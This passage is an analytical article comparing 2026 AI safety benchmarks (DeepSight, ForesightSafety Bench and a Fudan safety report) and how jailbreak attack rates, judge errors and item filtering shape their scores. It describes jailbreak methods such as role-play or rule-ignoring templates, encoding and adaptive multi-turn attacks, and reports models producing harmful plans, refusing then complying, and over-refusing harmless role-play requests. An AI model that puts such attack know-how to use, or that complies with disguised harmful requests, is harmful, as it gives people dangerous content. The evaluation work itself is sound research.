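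Reasoning models scored slightly higher than non-reasoning ones on tests with images, with 0.56 against 0.54 overall and 0.44 against 0.41 on algorithm-level robustness. Zhang and colleagues think reasoning helps a model compare the image with the text and notice a harmful request split between the two.

### Low scores outside the six dimensions

Scores were lower on the frontier-risk tests than on any of the content dimensions for text. The frontier-risk tests cover nine risks and rank the same 14 models very differently. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a fourth-tier model for content, came first with 74.9%, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which tied for the top content score, came twelfth.

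Average scores on the nine tests range from 96.7% on one about uncontrolled AI research and development to 18.8% on one about manipulation, where five models scored below 5%. Models averaged 46.0% on MASK, a test of honesty. A developer who used the lowest score in DeepSight to decide where to spend money would therefore start with manipulation.

However, it is unclear what the manipulation score measures. The code repository, AI45Lab's *DeepSafe*, describes the test as measuring resistance to manipulation in conversations. Zhang and colleagues use similar words but also discuss how hard it is to induce models to behave manipulatively. The model is the target of manipulation in the first reading and the manipulator in the second. If the model is the target, the test measures a kind of robustness, and the 18.8% would strengthen the case for work on robustness in general but would not be evidence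 about the dimension called algorithm safety.

### Which items count as algorithm safety

Readers need to know which prompts count toward the algorithm score to understand what it means. Neither the paper's main text nor the repository's front page lists which items belong to each dimension. AI45Lab links from the front page to a leaderboard and a separate Content Risk Report, which would be natural places for this information.

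The list of datasets doesn't show how items were assigned to the six dimensions. None of the eight datasets is devoted to data security or to networks, yet both dimensions have scores, so Zhang and colleagues must have sorted at least some items individually or by category. The datasets have their own categories, and so does the judge that DeepSafe offers as an alternative to the original scoring methods. *ProGuard* (2025), which introduces that judge, describes 11 main categories and 28 subcategories built from earlier safety datasets. Converting these labels into the six dimensions requires further rules.

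HarmBench is the only one of the eight text datasets that AI45Lab describes as a test of robustness against jailbreaks, but an evaluation can use HarmBench without including any jailbreak attacks. The original version wraps harmful requests in 16 attack methods, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, while Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the same kind of request directly. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSafe uses HarmBench's official evaluation scripts to follow its original protocol. They may have run the attacks as well, or only judged the responses in the original way.

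The SALAD-Bench scores appear to come from direct prompts. Users following the repository's instructions load the base set, which contains plain harmful requests and excludes the subset strengthened with attack methods. The published scores could, however, come from a different configuration.

DeepSafe's four stages also include no step at which an attacker reads a refusal and tries again, which means every attack in the data was prepared beforehand. Real attackers can adapt to the model, so if algorithm safety scores do measure resistance to attack, they probably overstate how well a model would resist a persistent attacker.

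The evidence about invented facts is thinner. In a discussion of Gemma-3-27B's internal representations, Zhang and colleagues report that the model scored 71.93% on SALAD-Bench and 39.87% on MedHallu. This 32-point difference is larger than the widest score gap for any model in the text table. If DeepSafe scores MedHallu as a simple yes-or-no test, Gemma did worse than it would have by guessing. Even a moderate number of such items could substantially lower a dimension's score. Version 1.0 of TC260's framework also lists unreliable output among the risks of models and algorithms.

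### Two readings of the score gap

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the mixture. Take a typical model with 0.80 on ethics and 0.65 on algorithms, which is close to the averages for both open-source and closed-source models. Suppose that a share *h* of the algorithm items are fact questions, which the model gets right at a rate *f*, and that it responds safely to the remaining items at a rate *r*. Then:

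0.65 = *h* × *f* + (1 − *h*) × *r*

If there are no fact questions, *r* is 0.65, and the whole 15-point gap comes from whatever the other items measure. If *f* is 0.40, roughly Gemma's result on MedHallu, and 37.5% of the items are fact questions, *r* is 0.80 and the model withstands attacks as well as it handles ethics prompts. If the fact questions are easier and the model answers 60% of them correctly, they must make up 75% of the items for *r* to reach 0.80. Fact questions could therefore account for all of the gap or none of it.

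If algorithm safety is mostly resistance to attack, a score of 0.65 means that about one in three prepared attacks gets an unsafe response. This leads fairly directly to the advice from Zhang and colleagues that developers should train models on disguised requests, or add safeguards that check responses for harm however the prompt is worded. Training models to refuse plain requests better would add little, because they already do well on those.

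Even on this reading, the 15 points would not measure only the effect of attacks, because the ethics prompts and the algorithm prompts ask for different things. A model might do poorly on a disguised request for hacking advice and almost as poorly on the plain version.

If algorithm safety is mostly factual reliability, 0.65 means that the model misjudges about a third of the answers it checks for invented content. A filter for dangerous instructions would let through a false answer about a drug, since nothing in it resembles a harmful request. Useful remedies would be access to reliable sources, training that rewards a model for admitting uncertainty, and human checking in fields such as medicine. The gap between the ethics and algorithm scores would also compare a model's willingness to refuse with its knowledge, rather than comparing two kinds of defence.

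Both readings fit the published text scores. The image results suggest that invented facts are not the only problem, but Gemma's MedHallu score and the weak results in specialist fields suggest that they are a substantial part of it for text. Separate HarmBench and HaluEval scores for each model, along with the list of items in each dimension, would be enough to work out how much of the problem invented facts account for.

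## ForesightSafety Bench: the same questions with and without attacks

DeepSight's ethics prompts and algorithm prompts ask for different things, so the gap between its scores can't isolate the effect of attacks. ForesightSafety Bench, also published in February 2026, allows a cleaner comparison. Its developers, at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), sent each model a set of harmful requests in four risk areas, first as direct prompts and then as jailbreaks. A large difference between the two results therefore comes from the attack, or from how the judge handles the responses to it.

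### Three tiers, 20 pillars, 94 dimensions

| Tier | Pillars | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | 7 | Six kinds of harmful content (privacy violations, illegal activity, misinformation, physical and psychological harm, hate, sexual content) and risky behaviour by AI agents |
| Extended | 5 | Robots, science, social behaviour such as deception, the environment, and catastrophic risks |
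| Industrial | 8 | Education, employment, government, media, infrastructure, finance, healthcare and law |

The pillars contain 94 narrower dimensions. For example, the science pillar has one for each of seven subjects, and each industry has three. The developers also give a total of 22 pillars, but the tiers add up to 20. The comparison between direct and attacked prompts covers basic content, science, the environment and industry. The other pillars mostly test models in scenarios, such as a robot receiving a dangerous order, and report a single rate.

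For basic content, the developers took prompts from older public sets, including AdvBench, JailbreakBench and SALAD-Bench. A language model sorted the prompts into the six categories, and researchers then removed ambiguous ones by hand. For newer subjects, researchers wrote the first examples themselves, used a model to produce variations and checked the results.

For the attacks, testers insert each harmful request into five fixed templates from a public collection. Each template tells the model to play a role or ignore its rules. GPT-4o judges most of the responses. The published rates imply 50 direct prompts per content category and five attacked versions of each, or 300 direct and 1,500 attacked responses per model. The developers call both results an attack success rate, although the direct prompts contain no attack.

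### Results for basic content

| Model | Direct prompts | Under attack | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.33% | 33.07% | +28.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.33% | 30.47% | +29.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.33% | 18.00% | +16.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00% | 4.33% | +4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00% | 0.27% | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% | +33.7 |

The models' results on direct prompts did not predict their results under attack. Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2 each gave 4 unsafe responses to 300 direct prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6. Under attack, Maverick gave 457 unsafe responses out of 1,500, Kimi K2 gave 270 and Claude gave 4.

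DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, a variant tuned for long reasoning, was the weakest model both with and without attacks. The standard DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 0.33% to 9.60% under attack, so the two models differ almost fivefold under the same attacks. The developers suggest that specialising a model for reasoning uses up capacity it needs for safety. These results are consistent with that idea, but the two models may also have had different safety training.

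ForesightSafety Bench tested 18 models on basic content with and without attacks. The average unsafe rate rose from 1.9% to 10.3% under attack, but four models (Speciale, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Maverick and Kimi K2) account for more than two thirds of the sum of the rates under attack. The average for the other 14 rose from 1.1% to 4.1%. Three models had lower rates under attack: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash (3.33% to 1.73%) and GLM-4.7 (3.00% to 2.40%).

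The attacks also worked in categories that most benchmarks would count as ethics. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no unsafe responses to the 50 direct prompts about hate but responded unsafely to 40.4% of the attacked versions. Across all 18 models, the attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses about hate from 1.4% to 11.1%. A model can therefore have a near-perfect ethics score and still produce hate speech when someone rewords the request.

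The increase was largest for some of the harms that models refuse most reliably. Unsafe responses rose from 0.4% to 12.2% for physical and psychological harm, but only from 4.0% to 6.2% for sexual content, which had the highest rate without attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests with and without attacks. The unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. The researchers reason that attacks have the most refusals to bypass where models refuse the most plain requests.

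Their overall rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The rates of the three smallest models rose by an average of about 21 points, which implies an average change close to zero for the five larger ones. In both benchmarks, then, attacks had a large effect that was concentrated in some of the models. Part of the increase may be judging error, however. The judge used by Maple and colleagues flagged as unsafe 37.9% of the attack-test responses that humans had labelled safe.

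### Comparison with DeepSight

DeepSight also reports text scores by dimension for three of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 26 points lower on algorithms than on ethics, Gemini 3 Flash 13 points lower, and Llama 3.3 70B 12 points lower. In ForesightSafety Bench, attacks reduced Llama's safe rate on basic content by 4 points, while Claude and Gemini did slightly better under attack.

Weakness against well-known jailbreak templates is therefore unlikely to explain the low algorithm scores of Claude and Gemini in DeepSight. Stronger attacks or questions about invented facts might explain them. The explanation for Llama is less clear, because the effect of attacks depended heavily on the subject. Its unsafe rate rose from 1.25% to 26.08% on industrial prompts and from 0.71% to 31.96% on environmental ones.

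The results with attacks are also a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The developers average over five templates, but an attacker can try all five and needs only one to work. For another type of attack, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the best of three versions succeeded on 69% of prompts against Mistral-7B, a small open model, while at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. Fixed templates are also weak attacks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), they succeeded less often against all three target models than persuasion did, and less often than two methods that adapt to the model's replies.

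### Why a rate can fall under attack

An attack that lowers the rate of unsafe responses has failed, but it matters why. Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested also did better under attack: Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The researchers list several possible reasons but say they cannot tell from their data which are correct.

- The model may fail to understand the transformed request, so it gives a useless answer.
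- The judge may fail to understand a response in an unusual format and label it safe.
- The model may recognise the jailbreak and refuse because of its form, whatever the request inside it.

Models probably didn't misunderstand the prompts in ForesightSafety Bench, because the templates are in ordinary language. Judging error is harder to rule out. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to phrase matching and 2.7% according to a judge model. In ForesightSafety Bench, however, GPT-4o judged the content responses both with and without attacks, and the templates don't ask for encoded output.

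Recognition of the templates is the most plausible explanation for Claude, since they are public and each one repeats distinctive wording that developers can train a model to refuse. Such training protects against people who copy a jailbreak from a website, but it may not protect against a new one. It can also make a model refuse harmless requests that use the same wording, such as a request to play a role-playing game. Sending harmless requests inside the templates would show whether a model reacts to the template or to harmful content.

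Chance is enough to explain small differences. GLM-4.7's results correspond to 9 unsafe responses out of 300 and 36 out of 1,500, and a few different answers to the direct prompts would have removed the difference.

### Science prompts without an attack

Science is the exception among the four areas with paired results. The table shows each area's average unsafe rate across all the models.

| Area | Models | Direct prompts | Under attack |
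|---|---|---|---|
| Basic content | 18 | 1.9% | 10.3% |
| Environment | 22 | 2.2% | 12.4% |
| Industry | 18 | 2.7% | 10.9% |
| Science | 13 | 25.0% | 23.8% |

The models already gave unsafe responses to direct science prompts about a quarter of the time. Twelve of the 13 models had rates between 23% and 27%, and Qwen3 Max had 29%. Every model had its highest rate in pharmacy, at 51% to 63%.

Many of the science prompts come from *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3,000 requests in six subjects, based on hazards named in laws and regulations. When Jiang and colleagues tested 26 models, the share of a model's responses that violated safety policies ranged from 10.6% to 87.8%, and pharmacology was the worst subject for 24 of the models. GPT-4.1 had a rate of 50.3%, although it can score close to zero on AdvBench, which uses simpler requests. A model can therefore refuse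 familiar harmful requests and still answer dangerous technical ones, even without a jailbreak.

Two features of SoSBench make its rates high. Jiang and colleagues kept only requests that could draw a harmful response from at least one of three small models, so the easiest requests to refuse are missing. They also used technical terms that only readers with specialist knowledge would recognise as dangerous. The requests are direct, with no template around them, but their vocabulary may hide the harm almost as well as a disguise would. ForesightSafety Bench similarly suggests that ordinary scientific wording can act as an accidental jailbreak.

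The direct rates in ForesightSafety Bench fall in a suspiciously narrow range. Jiang and colleagues found rates of 54.5% for Llama 3.3 70B and 71.9% for Qwen2.5 72B, but in ForesightSafety Bench the same models have rates of 25.6% and 24.4%. The pharmacy rates work out to 21 to 26 unsafe responses to 41 prompts for every model, including models that differ greatly on other tests. The judge may have flagged the same prompts almost regardless of the response, or the sample may have mixed prompts that nearly every model answers with prompts that nearly every model refuses. The two benchmarks also used different judges and different mixtures of prompts. There is good evidence that specialist content is a weak point, but 25% is not a reliable estimate of how weak.

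The average rate of unsafe responses barely changed under attack, but the rates of individual models changed a lot in both directions. They more than doubled for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, to between 52% and 55%, and rose from 24% to 37% for Kimi K2. Nine models had lower rates under attack. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 24.8% to 1.6% overall and from 63.4% to 0.5% in pharmacy, or from about 26 unsafe responses out of 41 to 1 out of 205.

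Chance cannot explain a fall of that size. If the direct rate is accurate, the template acted as a warning and made the model refuse requests it would otherwise have answered. Someone who wanted the information would then do better to ask plainly, and the attacked score would overstate the model's safety. If the judge instead flagged harmless technical answers to the direct prompts, the fall would mostly show that the model stopped answering. Publishing the responses, or having pharmacists label a sample of them, would help decide between these explanations.

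DeepSight's scores for specialist fields were also low, possibly in part because models invented medical facts. Another possible reason, based on SoSBench, is that models fail to refuse dangerous specialist requests.

### A robustness score based on photographs

ForesightSafety Bench's pillar on AI agents includes a dimension called robustness to adversaries and distributional shift. It tests models on images from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), not on jailbreaks. The set contains 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a handwritten note with an unrelated word. A model might see a clock beside the word "taxi" and have to choose which of the two the picture shows.

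Westerhoff and colleagues found that the notes reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 99.5% to 96.8%, and that of a smaller open model, LLaVA 7B, from 97.5% to 58.4%. This loss of accuracy is a serious problem for a robot or self-driving car that reads signs, but it doesn't measure whether a model will help with a crime.

The photograph results have little in common with the jailbreak results. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate under attack on basic content, 0.07%, but a failure rate of 28.1% on the photographs. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest, 45.33%, but a failure rate of zero on the photographs. That zero is hard to interpret because DeepSeek released Speciale as a text-only model. The standard DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B are also text-only, and they failed 49.1% and 50.0% of the time, about what guessing between two options would produce.

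Scalable oversight, another dimension in the same pillar, uses GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A "violation" on GPQA appears to mean a wrong answer, as it does for HaluEval and MedHallu in DeepSight.

### Old risks and new ones

The ForesightSafety Bench paper suggests that models do well on basic content because the industry has had time to build defences against it, but it describes these defences as filters for surface meaning that often miss intent. Jiang and colleagues similarly note that models are weaker in subjects that earlier benchmarks covered less. If that is right, models score better on older risks because developers have more training data on them.

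The results for basic content and science fit this account. Most of the content prompts come from well-known public sets, and nearly every model refuses them. The benchmark's newer scenarios also have high failure rates without any jailbreak template, ranging from 9% to 69% for robots, 22% to 66% for social behaviour and 12% to 68% for catastrophic risks. But these scenarios test different abilities. Some of the social ones test whether a model bluffs when it is in a weak position, and training it to refuse harmful requests would not necessarily affect whether it bluffs.

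The environmental and industrial prompts are better evidence because they test refusal, and they count against a simple version of the explanation. The developers wrote them for this benchmark, yet their average direct rates are 2.2% and 2.7%, close to the 1.9% for the older content prompts. New prompts can evidently still be easy to refuse, perhaps because dumping waste or faking financial records is obviously wrong, whereas recognising a dangerous pharmacy request takes specialist knowledge.

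Training coverage could also explain changes between model generations, because developers have had years to collect public jailbreak templates. The attacked rate on basic content fell from 33.07% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.73% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 18.00% for Kimi K2 to 0.73% for Kimi K2.5. It rose for Meta's models, from 4.33% for Llama 3.3 70B to 30.47% for the newer Llama 4 Maverick, so old public templates can still work on a new model.

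## The Fudan safety report: benchmark, adversarial, multilingual and compliance scores

The five fixed attack templates in ForesightSafety Bench had little effect on most models. A group led by Fudan University in Shanghai used 30 attacks, some of which adapt to the model's replies, and every language model it tested did worse under attack than on ordinary benchmarks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, scored each language model in four ways:

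- Benchmark: the safe rate on five existing safety tests.
- Adversarial: the safe rate on harmful requests that testers put through jailbreak attacks.
- Multilingual: how accurately the model sorts other people's prompts and responses into safe and unsafe, in 18 languages.
- Compliance: how often the model follows rules taken from three governance frameworks.

Version 1 of the report, dated 15 January 2026, covers two image generators and five language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Version 2, the latest, came out a day later without Doubao, so the Doubao scores below come from version 1.

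### Text scores with and without attacks

| Model | Benchmark | Adversarial | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59% | 54.26% | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06% | 41.17% | 46.9 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09% | 31.43% | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19% | 33.42% | 46.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60% | 46.39% | 20.2 |

The average gap between benchmark and adversarial scores is 40 points, more than twice the 17-point average gap between ethics and algorithm safety in DeepSight. Grok has the smallest gap, with the worst benchmark score by 14 points and the second-best adversarial score. Its gap is small mainly because it responded unsafely to many ordinary test prompts. A developer could shrink the gap by making a model worse at refusing plain requests, so the gap is not a useful target.

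### How the adversarial score is built

Ma and colleagues collected 100 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and datasets that accompany published attacks. They applied 30 attacks to each request. The attacks fall into ten types, including role play, encoding, rewriting, translation and conversations over several turns. They could send prompts and read responses but had no access to the models' internals.

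That makes 3,000 combinations of request and attack per model. The headline adversarial score is the share of responses that a judge model, Qwen3Guard, labelled safe. Because the score is an average over attacks, 54.26% for GPT-5.2 means that slightly more than half of its responses were judged safe, not that it resisted every attack on 54 of the 100 requests.

Ma and colleagues report the worst case separately, as the share of requests for which the model withstood all 30 attacks. They also report the share for which it withstood the three most effective attacks.

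| Model | Average (headline score) | Withstood top three attacks | Withstood all 30 | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.26% | 37% | 6% | 80.76% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 46.39% | 35% | 4% | 66.69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.17% | 29% | 2% | 59.68% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.42% | 27% | 0% | 42.07% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 31.43% | 22% | 0% | 38.52% |

At least one of the 30 attacks got past GPT-5.2 on 94 of the 100 requests. The three most effective attacks together succeeded on 63 of those. Only the other 27 attacks succeeded on the remaining 31, so a defence aimed only at the strongest attacks would leave those requests exposed.

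The worst-case figures are probably too pessimistic, however. Ma and colleagues used the judge that came with each attack, and some of those judges only check for stock refusal phrases. Even if each judge wrongly flagged only 5% of safe responses, and the errors were independent, a model that never produced anything harmful would still be flagged on at least one of the 30 attacks about 79% of the time.

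The project page that Ma and colleagues published with the report lists worst-case scores of 82% for GPT-5.2 and 12% for Doubao. The report itself gives 6% and 0%, which are the better figures to use because they match its tables and discussion.

A model's overall score depends on the mix of attacks in the test suite. Ma and colleagues found that fixed templates had limited success overall, as they did against most models in ForesightSafety Bench, while attacks that adapt over several turns remained consistently effective. Adding more fixed templates would therefore raise every model's score without making any model safer. Scores also depend on language. Under one attack, Grok responded safely 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese.

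### Refusals that count as unsafe

The refusal column is strange because all five models have a safe rate lower than their refusal rate. A refusal normally counts as a safe response, so the safe rate should be at least as high. GPT-5.2 refused 80.76% of the time but was safe only 54.26% of the time, so at least 26.5% of its responses were both refusals and unsafe, which is about a third of its refusals.

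Ma and colleagues explain that a model may refuse at first and then produce harmful content anyway, and they show examples of Gemini and Qwen3-VL doing something similar. This surely happens, but a third of all refusals is a lot, and the judge may be part of the reason. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3Guard labels responses safe, controversial or unsafe, and reports separately whether a response is a refusal. Strict mode counts controversial responses as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Ma and colleagues don't say which mode they used. In strict mode, a refusal that discusses a sensitive subject at length could count as unsafe.

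The two columns may also have been swapped. The mistake would have to be early, because the paper's discussion uses the same labels as its table, but the numbers would then make more sense. GPT-5.2 would be safe 80.76% of the time, and its gap would shrink from 37 points to 11. Gemini's gap would be 28 points, Qwen3-VL's 38 and Doubao's 44, while Grok's would disappear. Most of the models would still do much worse under attack, but the gap for the strongest model would be too small to support a dramatic conclusion.

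Alibaba makes both Qwen3Guard and Qwen3-VL, so Qwen3Guard could be biased towards Qwen3-VL. There is no obvious sign of this in the text results, where Qwen3-VL came fourth of five.

### What the benchmark score contains

The benchmark score is the plain average of five tests.

| Model | ALERT | Flames | BBQ | SORRY-Bench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.00% | 79.00% | 98.00% | 92.27% | 96.67% |
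| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.00% | 74.00% | 99.00% | 87.95% | 93.33% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 95.00% | 79.00% | 71.00% | 90.45% | 75.00% |
| Qwen3-VL | 90.00% | 77.00% | 45.00% | 92.27% | 96.67% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.00% | 65.00% | 70.00% | 60.68% | 58.33% |

ALERT covers a broad range of harmful requests, Flames tests values in Chinese, and BBQ tests social bias. SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 100 prompts each for ALERT, Flames and BBQ, 440 for SORRY-Bench and 60 for StrongREJECT. With 60 prompts, one different answer on StrongREJECT would change its score by 1.67 points.

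Ma and colleagues filtered easy items out of ALERT, Flames and BBQ. Filtering is a reasonable way to rank strong models that would all pass the easy items, but it lowers their scores. If the difficult items make up a fifth of the original ALERT, for example, and GPT-5.2 would have handled every item that was removed, its 92% on the filtered set would be 98.4% on the full one. A filtered score therefore can't be compared with a published score on the full benchmark, and it doesn't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

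Filtering also makes the score gap look smaller, because it lowers the benchmark scores without changing the adversarial ones. Some benchmark items are not direct prompts, which has the same effect. Ma and colleagues show an ALERT prompt with an added instruction to leave out any guidance, and a StrongREJECT prompt, which Doubao failed, that asks the model to play Machiavelli.

The adversarial score concerns harmful requests, so it is fairer to compare it with the two unfiltered refusal tests, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. The gap between their average and the adversarial score is 40 points for GPT-5.2, 49 for Gemini, 51 for Doubao, 61 for Qwen3-VL and 13 for Grok. These gaps still don't isolate the effect of the attacks. Only some of the 100 attacked requests come from StrongREJECT, and none of the benchmark scores covers exactly the same requests, whereas ForesightSafety Bench tested the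 same requests with and without attacks.

### Bias scores from 45% to 99%

Each BBQ item describes a situation and offers several answers, usually including "unknown". In one item about a teenager talking to an old man, Qwen3-VL answered that the old man was out of touch, although nothing in the text supported this. Qwen3-VL scored 45% on BBQ overall, Grok 70%, Doubao 71%, GPT-5.2 98% and Gemini 99%.

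Most evaluations would place a bias test such as BBQ under ethics, so these results contradict the idea that ethical scores are uniformly high. BBQ scores span 54 points, more than any model's gap between benchmark and adversarial scores. Qwen3-VL also tied with GPT-5.2 for the best score on both refusal tests, so training a model to decline harmful requests evidently does little to stop it from choosing a stereotype when the question looks harmless.

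The filter exaggerates the range of scores. Assuming, as before, that the difficult items are a fifth of the set and every model gets the removed items right, Qwen3-VL would score 89% on the full set instead of 45%, and Gemini 99.8% instead of 99%. The gap would shrink to about 11 points. Qwen3-VL would still be weak on the difficult items, but a reader who saw only the full-set scores might not notice.

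Without BBQ, Qwen3-VL's benchmark average also rises from 80% to 89%, which moves it from fourth place to second overall, and its gap widens from 47 points to 56, the largest of the five. One test with about 100 questions therefore determines whether Qwen3-VL looks like a fairly safe model with poor robustness or a mediocre model in both respects.

Evidence from other countries also suggests that social competence and resistance to attack are separate abilities. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 5,500 test cases covering ten country-language pairs, and scores jailbreak robustness and cultural awareness separately. Among the 37 models tested, those that did well on one did not always do well on the other.

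### Images reverse the gap for GPT-5.2

Ma and colleagues also tested the same language models on prompts that combine images and text.

| Model | Benchmark | Adversarial | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.14% | 97.24% | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 83.32% | 78.89% | −4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.53% | 75.44% | −7.1 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 72.04% | 58.68% | −13.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.97% | 68.34% | +0.4 |

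GPT-5.2 did better under attack, and Grok did about the same. Grok's three adversarial results average 69.00%, slightly above the published figure. The other three models did worse, but by much smaller margins than for text.

In the adversarial text tests, the testers ran attacks against each model, and some attacks adapted to the model's responses. For images, they sent the examples from three published attack sets unchanged. They explain that generating adversarial images against each model would take too long and give unstable results. The three sets date from 2023, 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so OpenAI could have trained it on similar prompts or on the sets themselves.

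The benchmark and adversarial tests also differ in what makes them difficult. The benchmarks include MemeSafetyBench, where the harm depends on cultural references, and MIS, where it appears only when several images are combined. GPT-5.2 scored 88.69% on MemeSafetyBench and 90.20% on MIS, its two lowest results. Models may detect aggressive jailbreaks more easily than harm that depends on context.

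The results also differ between attack sets, which the averages don't show. On VLJailbreakBench, which uses prompts that other models refined over several turns, GPT-5.2 was safe 98.54% of the time, Gemini 61.61%, Qwen3-VL 60.57% and Grok 45.65%. On the other two sets, all four scored at least 74%.

Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-5.2's image results make it reasonable to expect strong safety under attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Their text results cast doubt on this, because attacks that adapted over several turns were consistently effective, and one drew harmful output from GPT-5.2.

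DeepSight gave GPT-5.2 much lower image scores than the Fudan report did, although the two evaluations share two test sets. For images, Ma and colleagues count every refusal as safe, provided the judge agrees. If GPT-5.2 tends to refuse harmless requests about sensitive pictures, as DeepSight's developers observed, those refusals would raise its Fudan score and could lower its DeepSight score.

The safe rate for the two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, includes refusals on the benchmark but counts only harmless images under attack. Nano Banana Pro scored 60.00% on the benchmark and 54.00% under attack, and Seedream scored 47.94% and 19.67%. Seedream refused 58% of nudity prompts under one attack, which lowered its adversarial score. Ma and colleagues took the worse of two attacks for each category, which produced harmful images 27.67% of the time for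 Nano Banana Pro and 38.33% for Seedream. If refusals counted as safe, the adversarial scores would be about 72% and 62%, higher than the benchmark scores.

### Multilingual scores measure judging

For the multilingual score, the models acted as content moderators, classifying prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. A model can do this well and still comply with harmful requests, so the score is weak evidence of how the model itself behaves.

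The measure is F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are really unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the model flags. A perfect moderator scores 1. PolyGuardPrompts is a public test in 17 languages. ML-Bench, which Ma and colleagues built from regional AI rules, is a private test in 13 languages.

| Model | PolyGuard prompts | PolyGuard responses | ML-Bench prompts | ML-Bench responses | Average |
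|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 77.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 67.00% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 64.00% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 61.75% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 51.75% |

The summary in version 1 gives Grok 45.97% for multilingual safety, which is exactly its compliance score. That must be a copying error. For each of the other four models, the published multilingual score equals the average of its four F1 scores, and Grok's average is 61.75%. The summary also ranks Doubao last of the five models with 51.75%, which is impossible if Grok scored 45.97%.

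The models' scores are close together on PolyGuardPrompts and far apart on ML-Bench. ML-Bench appears to be an early form of the *BabelSafe* benchmark (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), released in May. The two share several authors, and both cover 13 language settings and start from regional regulations. BabelSafe's harder prompts hide a violation inside a professional or bureaucratic inquiry, which would explain why general-purpose models miss so many of them.

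GPT-5.2's lead may come partly from how the test was made. For BabelSafe, GPT-5 extracted the rules from the regulations and was one of five models that labelled the items. If ML-Bench was built the same way, GPT-5.2 would have an advantage because its predecessor helped set the labels. Human annotators agreed with BabelSafe's labels 81.6% of the time on average, so some apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements.

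### Compliance scores mix knowledge and behaviour

The compliance score averages results on NIST's risk management framework, the EU AI Act, and FEAT, a set of principles for finance from Singapore's monetary authority.

| Model | Average | FEAT | EU AI Act | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.22% | 82.86% | 89.63% | 98.17% |
| Qwen3-VL | 77.11% | 72.86% | 74.07% | 84.40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.54% | 74.29% | 71.11% | 75.23% |
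| Doubao 1.8 | 64.58% | 65.71% | 55.56% | 72.48% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 45.97% | 61.17% | 54.04% | 22.71% |

Grok's 45.97% is correct here, since it is the average of the three results beside it.

Language models split each framework into separate rules and wrote questions for each rule. Some questions are multiple choice or true/false, and others are open requests or jailbreak-style rewrites. The score therefore combines knowing a rule, following it, and following it under jailbreak attempts. A model can do well on one of these and poorly on another. For example, Ma and colleagues suggest that Doubao had difficulty with open-ended questions about the EU AI Act despite high accuracy on the structured ones.

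The failures in the report often follow undisguised requests. One request was for a research design linking facial features to political affiliation, a kind of biometric categorisation that the EU AI Act prohibits. GPT-5.2, which scored highest on all three frameworks, replied with a detailed technical plan and advice on auditing the system.

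## Three public leaderboards of 2026

The models in the Fudan report date from late 2025. Three organisations have since launched public leaderboards that cover newer models, and each scores safety differently. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. Gray Swan, an AI security company, gives the chance that an attack succeeds within a set number of attempts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, bases its score on both whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it answers harmless ones.

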